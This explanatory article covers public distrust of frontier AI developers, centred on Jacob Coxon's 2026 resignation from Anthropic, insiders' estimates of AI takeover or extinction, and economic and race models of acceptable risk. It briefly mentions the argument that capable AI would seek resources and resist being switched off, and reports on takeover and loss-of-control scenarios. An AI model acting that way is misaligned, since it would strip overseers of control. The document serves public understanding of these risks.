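# Public distrust of AI developers and its effect on AI governance

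## Where the charge comes from

Public distrust of AI developers is many people's reluctance to rely on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The most serious charge behind it is that these companies are risking everyone's lives, and some of the people who make this charge have helped build the systems. Governments have to decide how much of AI safety to leave to the companies, and that decision depends partly on whether the public thinks the companies deserve that responsibility.

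### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and posted his reasons on the social platform X. He wrote that Anthropic and its main rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. He used "self-improving" to mean AI systems that take over the work of building their successors.

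Little in Coxon's past suggested he would become a campaigner. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes a gifted mathematics student who went to Cambridge, tried commodity trading and left almost no trace online. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o among other projects, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its knowledge. He had therefore seen firsthand how companies make these models, but he held no senior post and did not work in safety research.

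The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* sets out most of Coxon's thread. He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, by contrast, understand the stakes in his account but race anyway, on the theory that no rival would be as careful. Coxon called that theory a "hubristic gamble". He proposed agreements between US companies on the pace of development, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. Fortune (2026) complained that his post left the public "unsure what to do next", which fits the opening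 post better than the thread as a whole.

Readers attributed several claims to him that he did not make. He said that the safety work at both companies is too weak for the pressure it operates under. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, he never alleged that it is fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he worried about what a race would make Anthropic do later, but had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he gave away no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers tell one another. He also does not oppose AI as such. In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he calls it a useful technology and warns that chatbots "are not the final form". His resignation is therefore testimony about what insiders believe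 and the pressures they work under, and does not document any particular act of misconduct.

Coxon's motives drew scrutiny at once. Sceptics have long seen talk of extinction as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful (Huamani, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value. Staff there must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He probably gave up a lot of money. According to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, and most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires.

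He still held shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" but did not promise to part with them. After several days of ridicule, he pledged their whole value to AI safety organisations. The publicity was also partly planned. Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, and he took advice from friends and people in AI safety, who then spread his words. Some AI enthusiasts see this as a coordinated plot to obtain regulation that suits the largest companies. Coxon says the decision to leave was his own. The shares he forfeited are good evidence that he was not talking up Anthropic's value, but they have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

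### Earlier warnings

More senior people had said much the same before him. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI and who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). On 30 May, hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Even then, some newspapers asked whether the companies wanted publicity or a chance to help write their own regulation.

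The departures of 2024 centred on OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, left in the spring and refused to sign exit papers that barred him from criticising the company. Departing employees who did not sign stood to lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, after press reports caused an outcry. The episode shows that the silence of former employees is poor evidence that they were content. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the same month, as did Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling superintelligent systems with him. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and went to Anthropic.

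Anthropic largely escaped such rebukes until 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma resigned from its safeguards team with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Gizmodo remarked that he did not name the perils beyond a footnote about a "poly-crisis". In July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking for ways to slow AI development. Coxon resigned in September, criticising both the company Leike had criticised and the competitor Leike had joined, and left the industry. Lichtenberg passes over this difference when he calls the two resignation posts nearly identical.

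Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. By 10 September, Fortune put the count for Coxon's post above 150 million. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods, and X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several. Hinton's warning and the 2023 statement spread mainly through newspapers and broadcasters, for which no comparable count exists. Coxon attributed his post's wider reach to timing.

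### What developers do, and what they fear

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They start with pretraining, in which a model gains its base of knowledge from vast amounts of data. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* describes this as the core, computationally intensive phase. Further training makes the model a usable product, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Staff then test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and managers decide whether to release it and with what safeguards.

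Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. So the company that hopes to profit from a model also judges whether the model is safe, unless it lets an independent evaluator (an outside body) test its models or check its safety claims.

Existential risk is the risk that humans go extinct, or survive but permanently lose control over the future. Coxon's supporters inside Anthropic do not attribute such a risk to the models now on sale. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He said that the danger from current models is low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He worries instead about superintelligence reached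 through recursive self-improvement.

That phrase means AI systems improving AI systems. Researchers already use models to write code and run experiments for the next model. If each new model does more of this work and does it better, its successor arrives sooner and with less work from human researchers. Coxon told the news agency AFP in November that the process could compress "decades of AI research into months" and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027, a date that is Coxon's personal forecast.

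Speed matters more because developers cannot yet rule out misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who answered Coxon in public, wrote that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Under recursive self-improvement, developers would rely on those methods while the systems changed faster than anyone could study them.

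### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone whose conduct one cannot check. Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and good will that would justify such reliance, whether or not anyone gives it. People may distrust a careful company because its industry has a bad name, or trust a careless one for years because it has a good reputation. Opinion polls measure trust, but judging trustworthiness requires looking at what a company does, which outsiders often can't see.

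A dispute at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. In October 2026 the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI attributes the dismissals to violations of its rules on sensitive information and denies any connection with safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). The researchers dispute this. They told the *Wall Street Journal* that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had been warning colleagues about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control (carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). OpenAI's investigators have seen evidence that the public has not, so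 readers have to decide whom to believe without being able to check either account.

### Three complaints

"Gambling with our lives" runs together three complaints that rest on different evidence and call for different remedies.

One claim is that the technology is dangerous. This claim is about AI itself, and would apply equally to a system built by a university or a government. Coxon has strong support for it among his former colleagues. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger replied "Jacob is correct here", put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future, and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

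A person can agree that the danger is real and still reject the complaint that companies are moving too fast, which concerns their conduct. Hubinger comes close to this position. In the same reply, he wrote that he believes Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to square with Coxon's statement that neither company is acting responsibly. Press accounts of insiders "confirming" the charge tend to omit this difference. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, went further than Hubinger and called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic replied in City AM that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases. That reply concerns speed and care. The company hardly disagrees with its critics about the danger, since it speaks of "unprecedented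 risks" itself.

Coxon's remaining complaint is that companies have no right to decide alone, because they would be imposing a risk on others who haven't agreed to bear it. Better safeguards reduce this complaint but don't resolve it, since even a slow and scrupulous developer would impose some risk. Coxon made this point when he objected to a company settling such a gamble in its internal chat, and again in November, when he called it "insane" that for-profit companies build the technology at all. Darren Jones, a former UK Treasury minister, reached a similar conclusion without taking a side on the danger. In a letter calling for an international treaty, he wrote that the debate ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype", and "either way, governments must now step in". His argument depends on the danger being uncertain, because if there were plainly no danger,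 the public would have no risk to consent to.

Several steps lie between complaints like these and a law, and any of them can fail. People outside the industry have to accept the argument that developers are endangering everyone. Companies whose leaders accept it keep building anyway, and people come to trust or distrust developers based on the companies' conduct and on who reports it. Distrust leads people to demand rules if they also think government could do better, and it affects elections if the issue has enough salience (the weight voters give it compared with other issues). Developers can respond with self-regulation (rules they set and enforce for themselves), and legislators with binding rules or, in the United States, preemption (a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject).

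## The argument that developers are risking everyone's lives

Nearly seven months before Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar charge against governments. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke to AFP at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026. In the interview, carried by NDTV, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He was less critical of the companies' heads. He believes that each of them would like to stop but cannot do so alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried.

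Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Developers themselves think there is a substantial chance that their technology will cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would fall on everyone, including people who never use AI.
3. The people exposed to the danger have not agreed to it.
4. The gains go disproportionately to the developers.
5. Governments should therefore not permit developers to carry on.

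The argument depends on an unstated moral rule that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death for private gain without their consent. Developers who believe they may kill everyone are reckless given that belief, whether or not it is true. Similarly, someone who points a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger does wrong even if the chamber turns out to be empty, because he thought it might be loaded. This recklessness may be reason enough to distrust the developers. A ban needs more justification, because a government that blocks a possibly enormous benefit should have some grounds for thinking the danger is real.

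### What insiders estimate

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, divides the argument that advanced AI is dangerous into three claims. The first is that engineers can in principle build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. The second is that they could do so fairly soon, and the third is that the machine may act at human expense unless they prevent misalignment.

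Häggström thinks the claim about what is possible follows from two natural assumptions, that human intelligence is far below the maximum possible and that computers can do the information processing that brains do. He considers the timing much more open to debate. He bases the claim about misalignment partly on the theory that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would help a capable system achieve almost any aim, and partly on laboratory findings of misbehaviour in current models. None of this yields a percentage, and people who give one are combining their confidence in all three claims into a single number.

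Hubinger's estimate is the plainest. Paul Christiano has given several estimates. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made modern chatbots usable, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto, in a series named after Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced him to the audience. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his remarks there alongside figures he gave in September, and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the lectures directly.

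| Who and when | Outcome | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Within one year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Within three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | Within one year | "Maybe" 20% |
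| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | If companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can; no period given | About 50% |

These figures describe different events, so averaging them would make no sense. Hubinger's figure is for extinction. Christiano's is for "takeover", by which he means that AI systems pursue their own aims and decide what happens in the world. Some or all people might survive that. His coin flip also assumes that the industry moves at full speed. He does not expect that, so he thinks the real risk is much lower, though he still calls it exceptionally high even if governments respond realistically. Wilkins drops the full-speed condition in his opening line and applies the coin flip to "the next year or so".

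Accounts of Christiano's view vary. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who summarised it as a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. This is different from the chance that such a system would act. Infobae reports that Christiano called the risk "material" within six to 12 months, while BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) gives the period as six to 18 months. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) makes clear that he was speaking for himself, not for the foundation or its board.

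Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, accepts that the danger is real but distrusts confident predictions of doom. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers risks including misalignment, misuse and the concentration of power. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes passages in which Amodei writes that people who do not build AI every day misjudge how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if laboratory work has given Amodei grounds for optimism, he owes everyone else the details.

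### Opinions and frequencies

AI has never taken over the world, so nobody can check an estimate such as a 10 per cent chance of takeover against past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Christiano acknowledged to his audience that he has no mathematical model and that any figure expresses a subjective opinion.

Such opinions can change substantially in a short time. In September Christiano put the chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4 per cent. Two months later he gave about 20 per cent for a somewhat broader set of outcomes over the same span. He had seen new evidence in between, including a burst of mathematical results in October that he thought exceeded the previous decade's progress. He also cited a test made up of freelance jobs of about ten hours each, where the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent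 in a year. This evidence concerns ability, so it bears much more directly on how soon very powerful systems will arrive than on whether they would turn against people.

Insiders do have the advantage of seeing models before release. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but said in the same article that it was reckless to ignore people with that access. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that concern generally rises with seniority, which suggests that knowing more about the technology is not reassuring. But Marks and Hubinger both work on safety, a field that attracts people who already take the danger seriously. Christiano complained that companies hold the key information. He said that three researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, spent weeks looking at private data inside Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but could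 not publish their results.

Sceptics think the numbers have no foundation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a 2023 post in which Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, put the probability of doom below 1 per cent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses other critics' argument that talk of doomsday distracts from harm AI already does. Wilkins doubts that the insiders mean what they say, arguing that if Christiano believed his own figures, he would be ripping the wires out of the walls instead of sitting on the board. But people do keep working on things they fear, and competition between companies gives them a reason to.

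The sceptics are right that nobody should treat 10 per cent as a measurement, but LeCun's figure is also a personal judgement. If the high estimates lack a foundation, so do the low ones. Häggström argues that because nobody can calculate the risk, developers should show convincingly that it is small before they deploy a system, and he thinks they have failed to do so.

### How much risk the gains could justify

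Even a real risk might be worth taking if the gains were large enough. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who models growth, tried to work out how large they would have to be. He did the first calculations out of curiosity, and the result surprised him, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow.

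Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability d of killing everyone. After T years consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−dT). Society chooses T to make expected well-being as large as possible:

e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the utility, or well-being, a person gets from consuming an amount c, and death has a utility of zero. Population size and the rate at which people discount the future scale the whole expression, so they do not affect the best choice of T.

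One more year of AI brings extra growth of g and a probability d of losing everything. To put both in the same units, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. He writes it as v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as d × v(c) is less than g. Society should therefore stop when

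v(c) = g/d

In the United States, a year of life is typically valued at $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v starts at roughly 6. Jones sets g at 10 per cent, five times the long-run American growth rate, and d at 1 per cent, so g/d is 10. People should then keep using AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them as they get richer.

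Under log utility, people tire of extra consumption slowly, because each doubling adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are. In this case, v equals a constant plus the logarithm of consumption. For v to rise by 4, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so society would be accepting a one in three chance of extinction.

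Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility, to describe how fast the benefit of extra consumption declines. At a coefficient of 2, well-being has an upper limit. If today's consumption is set to 1, v equals 7 times consumption, minus 1, so v is 6 today and reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 per cent. Society should stop at that point, after 4.5 years and a total risk of about 4 per cent. At a coefficient of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 per cent.

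The answers differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about how much wealth adds to well-being. Under log utility, well-being keeps rising with wealth without limit, so decades of growth can outweigh a large chance of death. If well-being has a ceiling, most of the benefit comes early, and after that people are risking long and comfortable lives for luxuries they hardly need.

The yearly risk matters just as much. If d is 2 per cent, then g/d is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, and society should not use the technology at all, whatever its attitude to risk. With these figures, the threshold is about 1.7 per cent a year. Spread evenly over a decade, Hubinger's 10 per cent comes to slightly more than 1 per cent a year, which is below the threshold, though he said "more than" 10. Christiano's September estimate of 15 per cent over three years comes to more than 5 per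 cent a year, well above the threshold, but he was estimating loss of control, which need not mean extinction. The model's result depends heavily on the yearly risk, which nobody knows, and Jones calls his own two values for it "completely made up".

In a richer version, Jones treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. At a coefficient of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 per cent, because of the ceiling. But the limit rises to 29 per cent if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Longer life offsets the danger directly because both depend on how likely people are to die, and extra years do not lose their value the way extra wealth does. LeCun's figure is below all these limits. Hubinger's is above the limits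 that assume no gain in life expectancy but may be below the one that does, so two people could agree on the risk and still disagree about the gamble because only one of them expects AI to cure disease.

Several of Jones's simplifications favour going ahead. He leaves out the possibility that waiting, or spending on safety, would lower the risk. He treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, which many people would dispute. He also assumes that everyone shares equally in the gains from growth. If developers keep most of those gains, as their critics claim, an ordinary person should tolerate less risk than Jones calculates. Even with equal shares, people would disagree about how much risk to accept, because the poor benefit more from an extra dollar and so have more reason to gamble than the rich.

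### Whether anyone can consent

A gamble can be good for people on average and still wrong them if nobody asks them first. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people his models might endanger. Häggström thinks every difference between the two cases strengthens Altman's duty of restraint. That is doubtful for the difference in benefits, because by Jones's figures a longer life could justify much more risk than a shorter taxi ride.

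The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for taking a risk this large without asking the people exposed to it. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, though their written analysis still called for further work, and the project's leaders went ahead without knowing, as physicists do now, that it could not have happened.

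In medicine, informed consent means that each patient may refuse. If every person on earth could veto a risky technology, no large project would go ahead. But if some people have no veto, it is misleading to speak of informed consent, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in work that Häggström cites. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority can still vote to endanger a minority, so its agreement would make the decision legitimate without making the risk voluntary for everyone.

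Societies already let industries endanger people who never agreed to it, but public authorities set the limits. Under American aviation guidance, a failure severe enough to cause a catastrophic crash should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that, for people living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk Americans ordinarily face from all other accidents, or roughly one in two million a year. A risk of 1 per cent a year, close to what Hubinger's estimate implies, is some 20,000 times higher and applies to the whole of humanity.

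This comparison is between an engineering calculation and an opinion. Engineers can test pumps, valves and turbines and work out how often a combination of them will fail, and nobody can yet do that for a superintelligence. But aviation and nuclear regulators do not relax their requirements because a risk is unknown. They expect the operator to make the case for safety before the aircraft flies or the reactor starts, and Häggström asks the same of AI developers.

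Häggström notes that a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product, though he hesitates to rest his case on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for AI's potential benefits. He puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because he hopes AI could save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

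### The surgery argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make human extinction a subject of academic study, so his reply to the comparison with Russian roulette surprised many of his readers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which cites Russell's earlier use of the comparison, instead compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Refusing to play Russian roulette keeps a person safe, but refusing to build superintelligence leaves everyone still ageing, and about 170,000 people die every day.

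Bostrom's basic calculation takes one line. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The assumption about medicine does most of the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent.

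Bostrom also considers how long to wait before launching superintelligence while safety research lowers the risk. In his simplest model of timing, about 2.5 per cent of people die of ordinary causes each year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, then by his formula people who want to live as long as possible should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, because waiting any longer would lose more expected life than it saved. If the risk started at 50 per cent, they would wait a little over nine years. In more elaborate versions of the model, the best time to pause is just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study that system directly. That pause often lasts months or a few years.

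Bostrom tolerates far more risk than Jones does, mainly because he expects more from medicine. Jones assumes that AI would halve the death rate, whereas Bostrom assumes that it would cut the rate by a factor of 35. The 97 per cent figure also depends on counting a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom relaxes that assumption later in the paper and finds that people should wait somewhat longer.

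Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom writes nothing about consent, which a surgeon asks for before operating. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess about public opinion, but Bostrom's own analysis gives it some support by showing that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want an early launch, while the young and comfortable do better to wait. In the analogy, then, billions of patients with different conditions would all undergo the same operation, and none of them could refuse it.

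Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised related objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. They argued that people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand, and a world that does not end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and replied that concern for one's children is a reason to wait longer while concern for one's parents is a reason to hurry.

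The sharpest exchange was about future generations. Bostrom counts only people now alive, and one commenter argued that this decides the answer in advance, because it makes extinction no worse than the death of everyone now living. Bostrom said that he would not endorse this view as the whole truth and was working out what follows from one part of a more complicated ethics. He also argued that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived. The commenter answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and Bostrom replied that they spend much less on such things than on people alive now. The weight given to future people greatly affects how much risk is acceptable. In Jones's model, if AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases.

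Other commenters questioned whether superintelligence is the only way to lengthen lives, since medical research might also do so. Bostrom agreed that progress in medical research would justify a longer wait for superintelligence, though he thinks it has been slow. Commenters also questioned whether death is the worst outcome. A superintelligence that obeyed a powerful few might leave everyone else alive in permanent servitude, which some people would consider worse than dying.

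Bostrom shows that doing nothing is also dangerous. A person who cares mainly about their own lifespan, and who expects AI to defeat ageing, could reasonably accept a 10 per cent risk. He does not show that a company may accept that risk on the person's behalf, and he says his analysis supports no particular policy.

Bostrom is also wary of concluding from these premises that AI development should be banned. A government that halts civilian development might exempt its armed forces, which would move the work into secret military programmes. A ban in some countries could give the lead to less careful ones, and a worldwide ban might require surveillance and control that would themselves be dangerous. He sees fewer drawbacks in a leading company using its head start to take extra precautions, but notes that such leads now last only a few months. Christiano weighs these difficulties differently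 and thinks companies should probably slow down now, while they build the security and risk management they would need in order to stop later. Russell wants governments to act together, but the three AI summits before New Delhi produced only voluntary promises from the companies.

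## Why companies that fear the technology keep building it

Companies may keep building AI they fear because each worries about what a competitor would do if it stopped. Under that pressure, developers who sincerely want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. Many people find it hard to believe that anyone would build a machine they thought might kill them. Some conclude that the warnings are a sales pitch, and others that the companies are reckless.

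### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

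A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival team's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. If e = 0, the team does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of building a safe AI and nobody is in danger. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent. Its AI would then have a 90 per cent chance of being safe, so its chance of winning safely is about 53.6 per cent. That is still above 50 per cent, so the team gains by lowering its safety.

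The other team has the same incentive, so the two teams undercut each other until both reach a safety of 0.5. Each then has a 25 per cent chance of winning safely. A team that cut further to 0.4 would lower its chance to 23.8 per cent, and one that went back up to 0.6 would lower it to 24.3 per cent. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Both are worse off than when they started, and the chance of disaster is now 50 per cent.

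The general formula comes from the same weighing of gains and losses. With n teams, a small cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

s = µ/(en)

and if µ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

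| Teams | Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by skimping on safety. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. So does a higher µ, the importance of skill in winning, because skimping on safety then gains a team less ground.

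In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model of an AI race, teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak can catch up only by dropping precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead of the next has a safety level of only 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to the case where teams know nothing, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now publish test scores with each release, which brings them nearer to the case where capability is public.

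The one exception to the rule about numbers is that extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

These percentages depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the first AI ends the race, and every precaution slows a team down. Real developers sell one product after another and may lose customers after an accident, so they have a reason to be careful that the model's teams lack. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that nobody can do this at present.

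Enmity between teams matters most, because without it every team chooses complete safety, however many teams there are. But a team that bears its rival no ill will may still race if it thinks the rival is less careful. If it works at a safety level of 0.9 and believes the rival works at 0.5, it would expect its own victory to raise the chance of a safe outcome by 40 percentage points, and it might sacrifice some safety to win.

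### The case for a careful leader

Companies defend themselves by arguing that someone will build the technology anyway, so careful people should lead its development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way. He writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless.

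*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger of AI depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. A company that does this well, and induces others to copy it, could leave the world safer than if the company did not exist. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", by which he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

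Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The race model leaves out this effect because its teams cannot attract staff or customers by being careful. Amodei gives no figures, though, and he is judging his own company's strategy.

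Amodei also admits that when a company leads, it gains influence over others but speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best practices are far from adequate. He adds that a company could set an example from second place, a point Amodei partly accepts.

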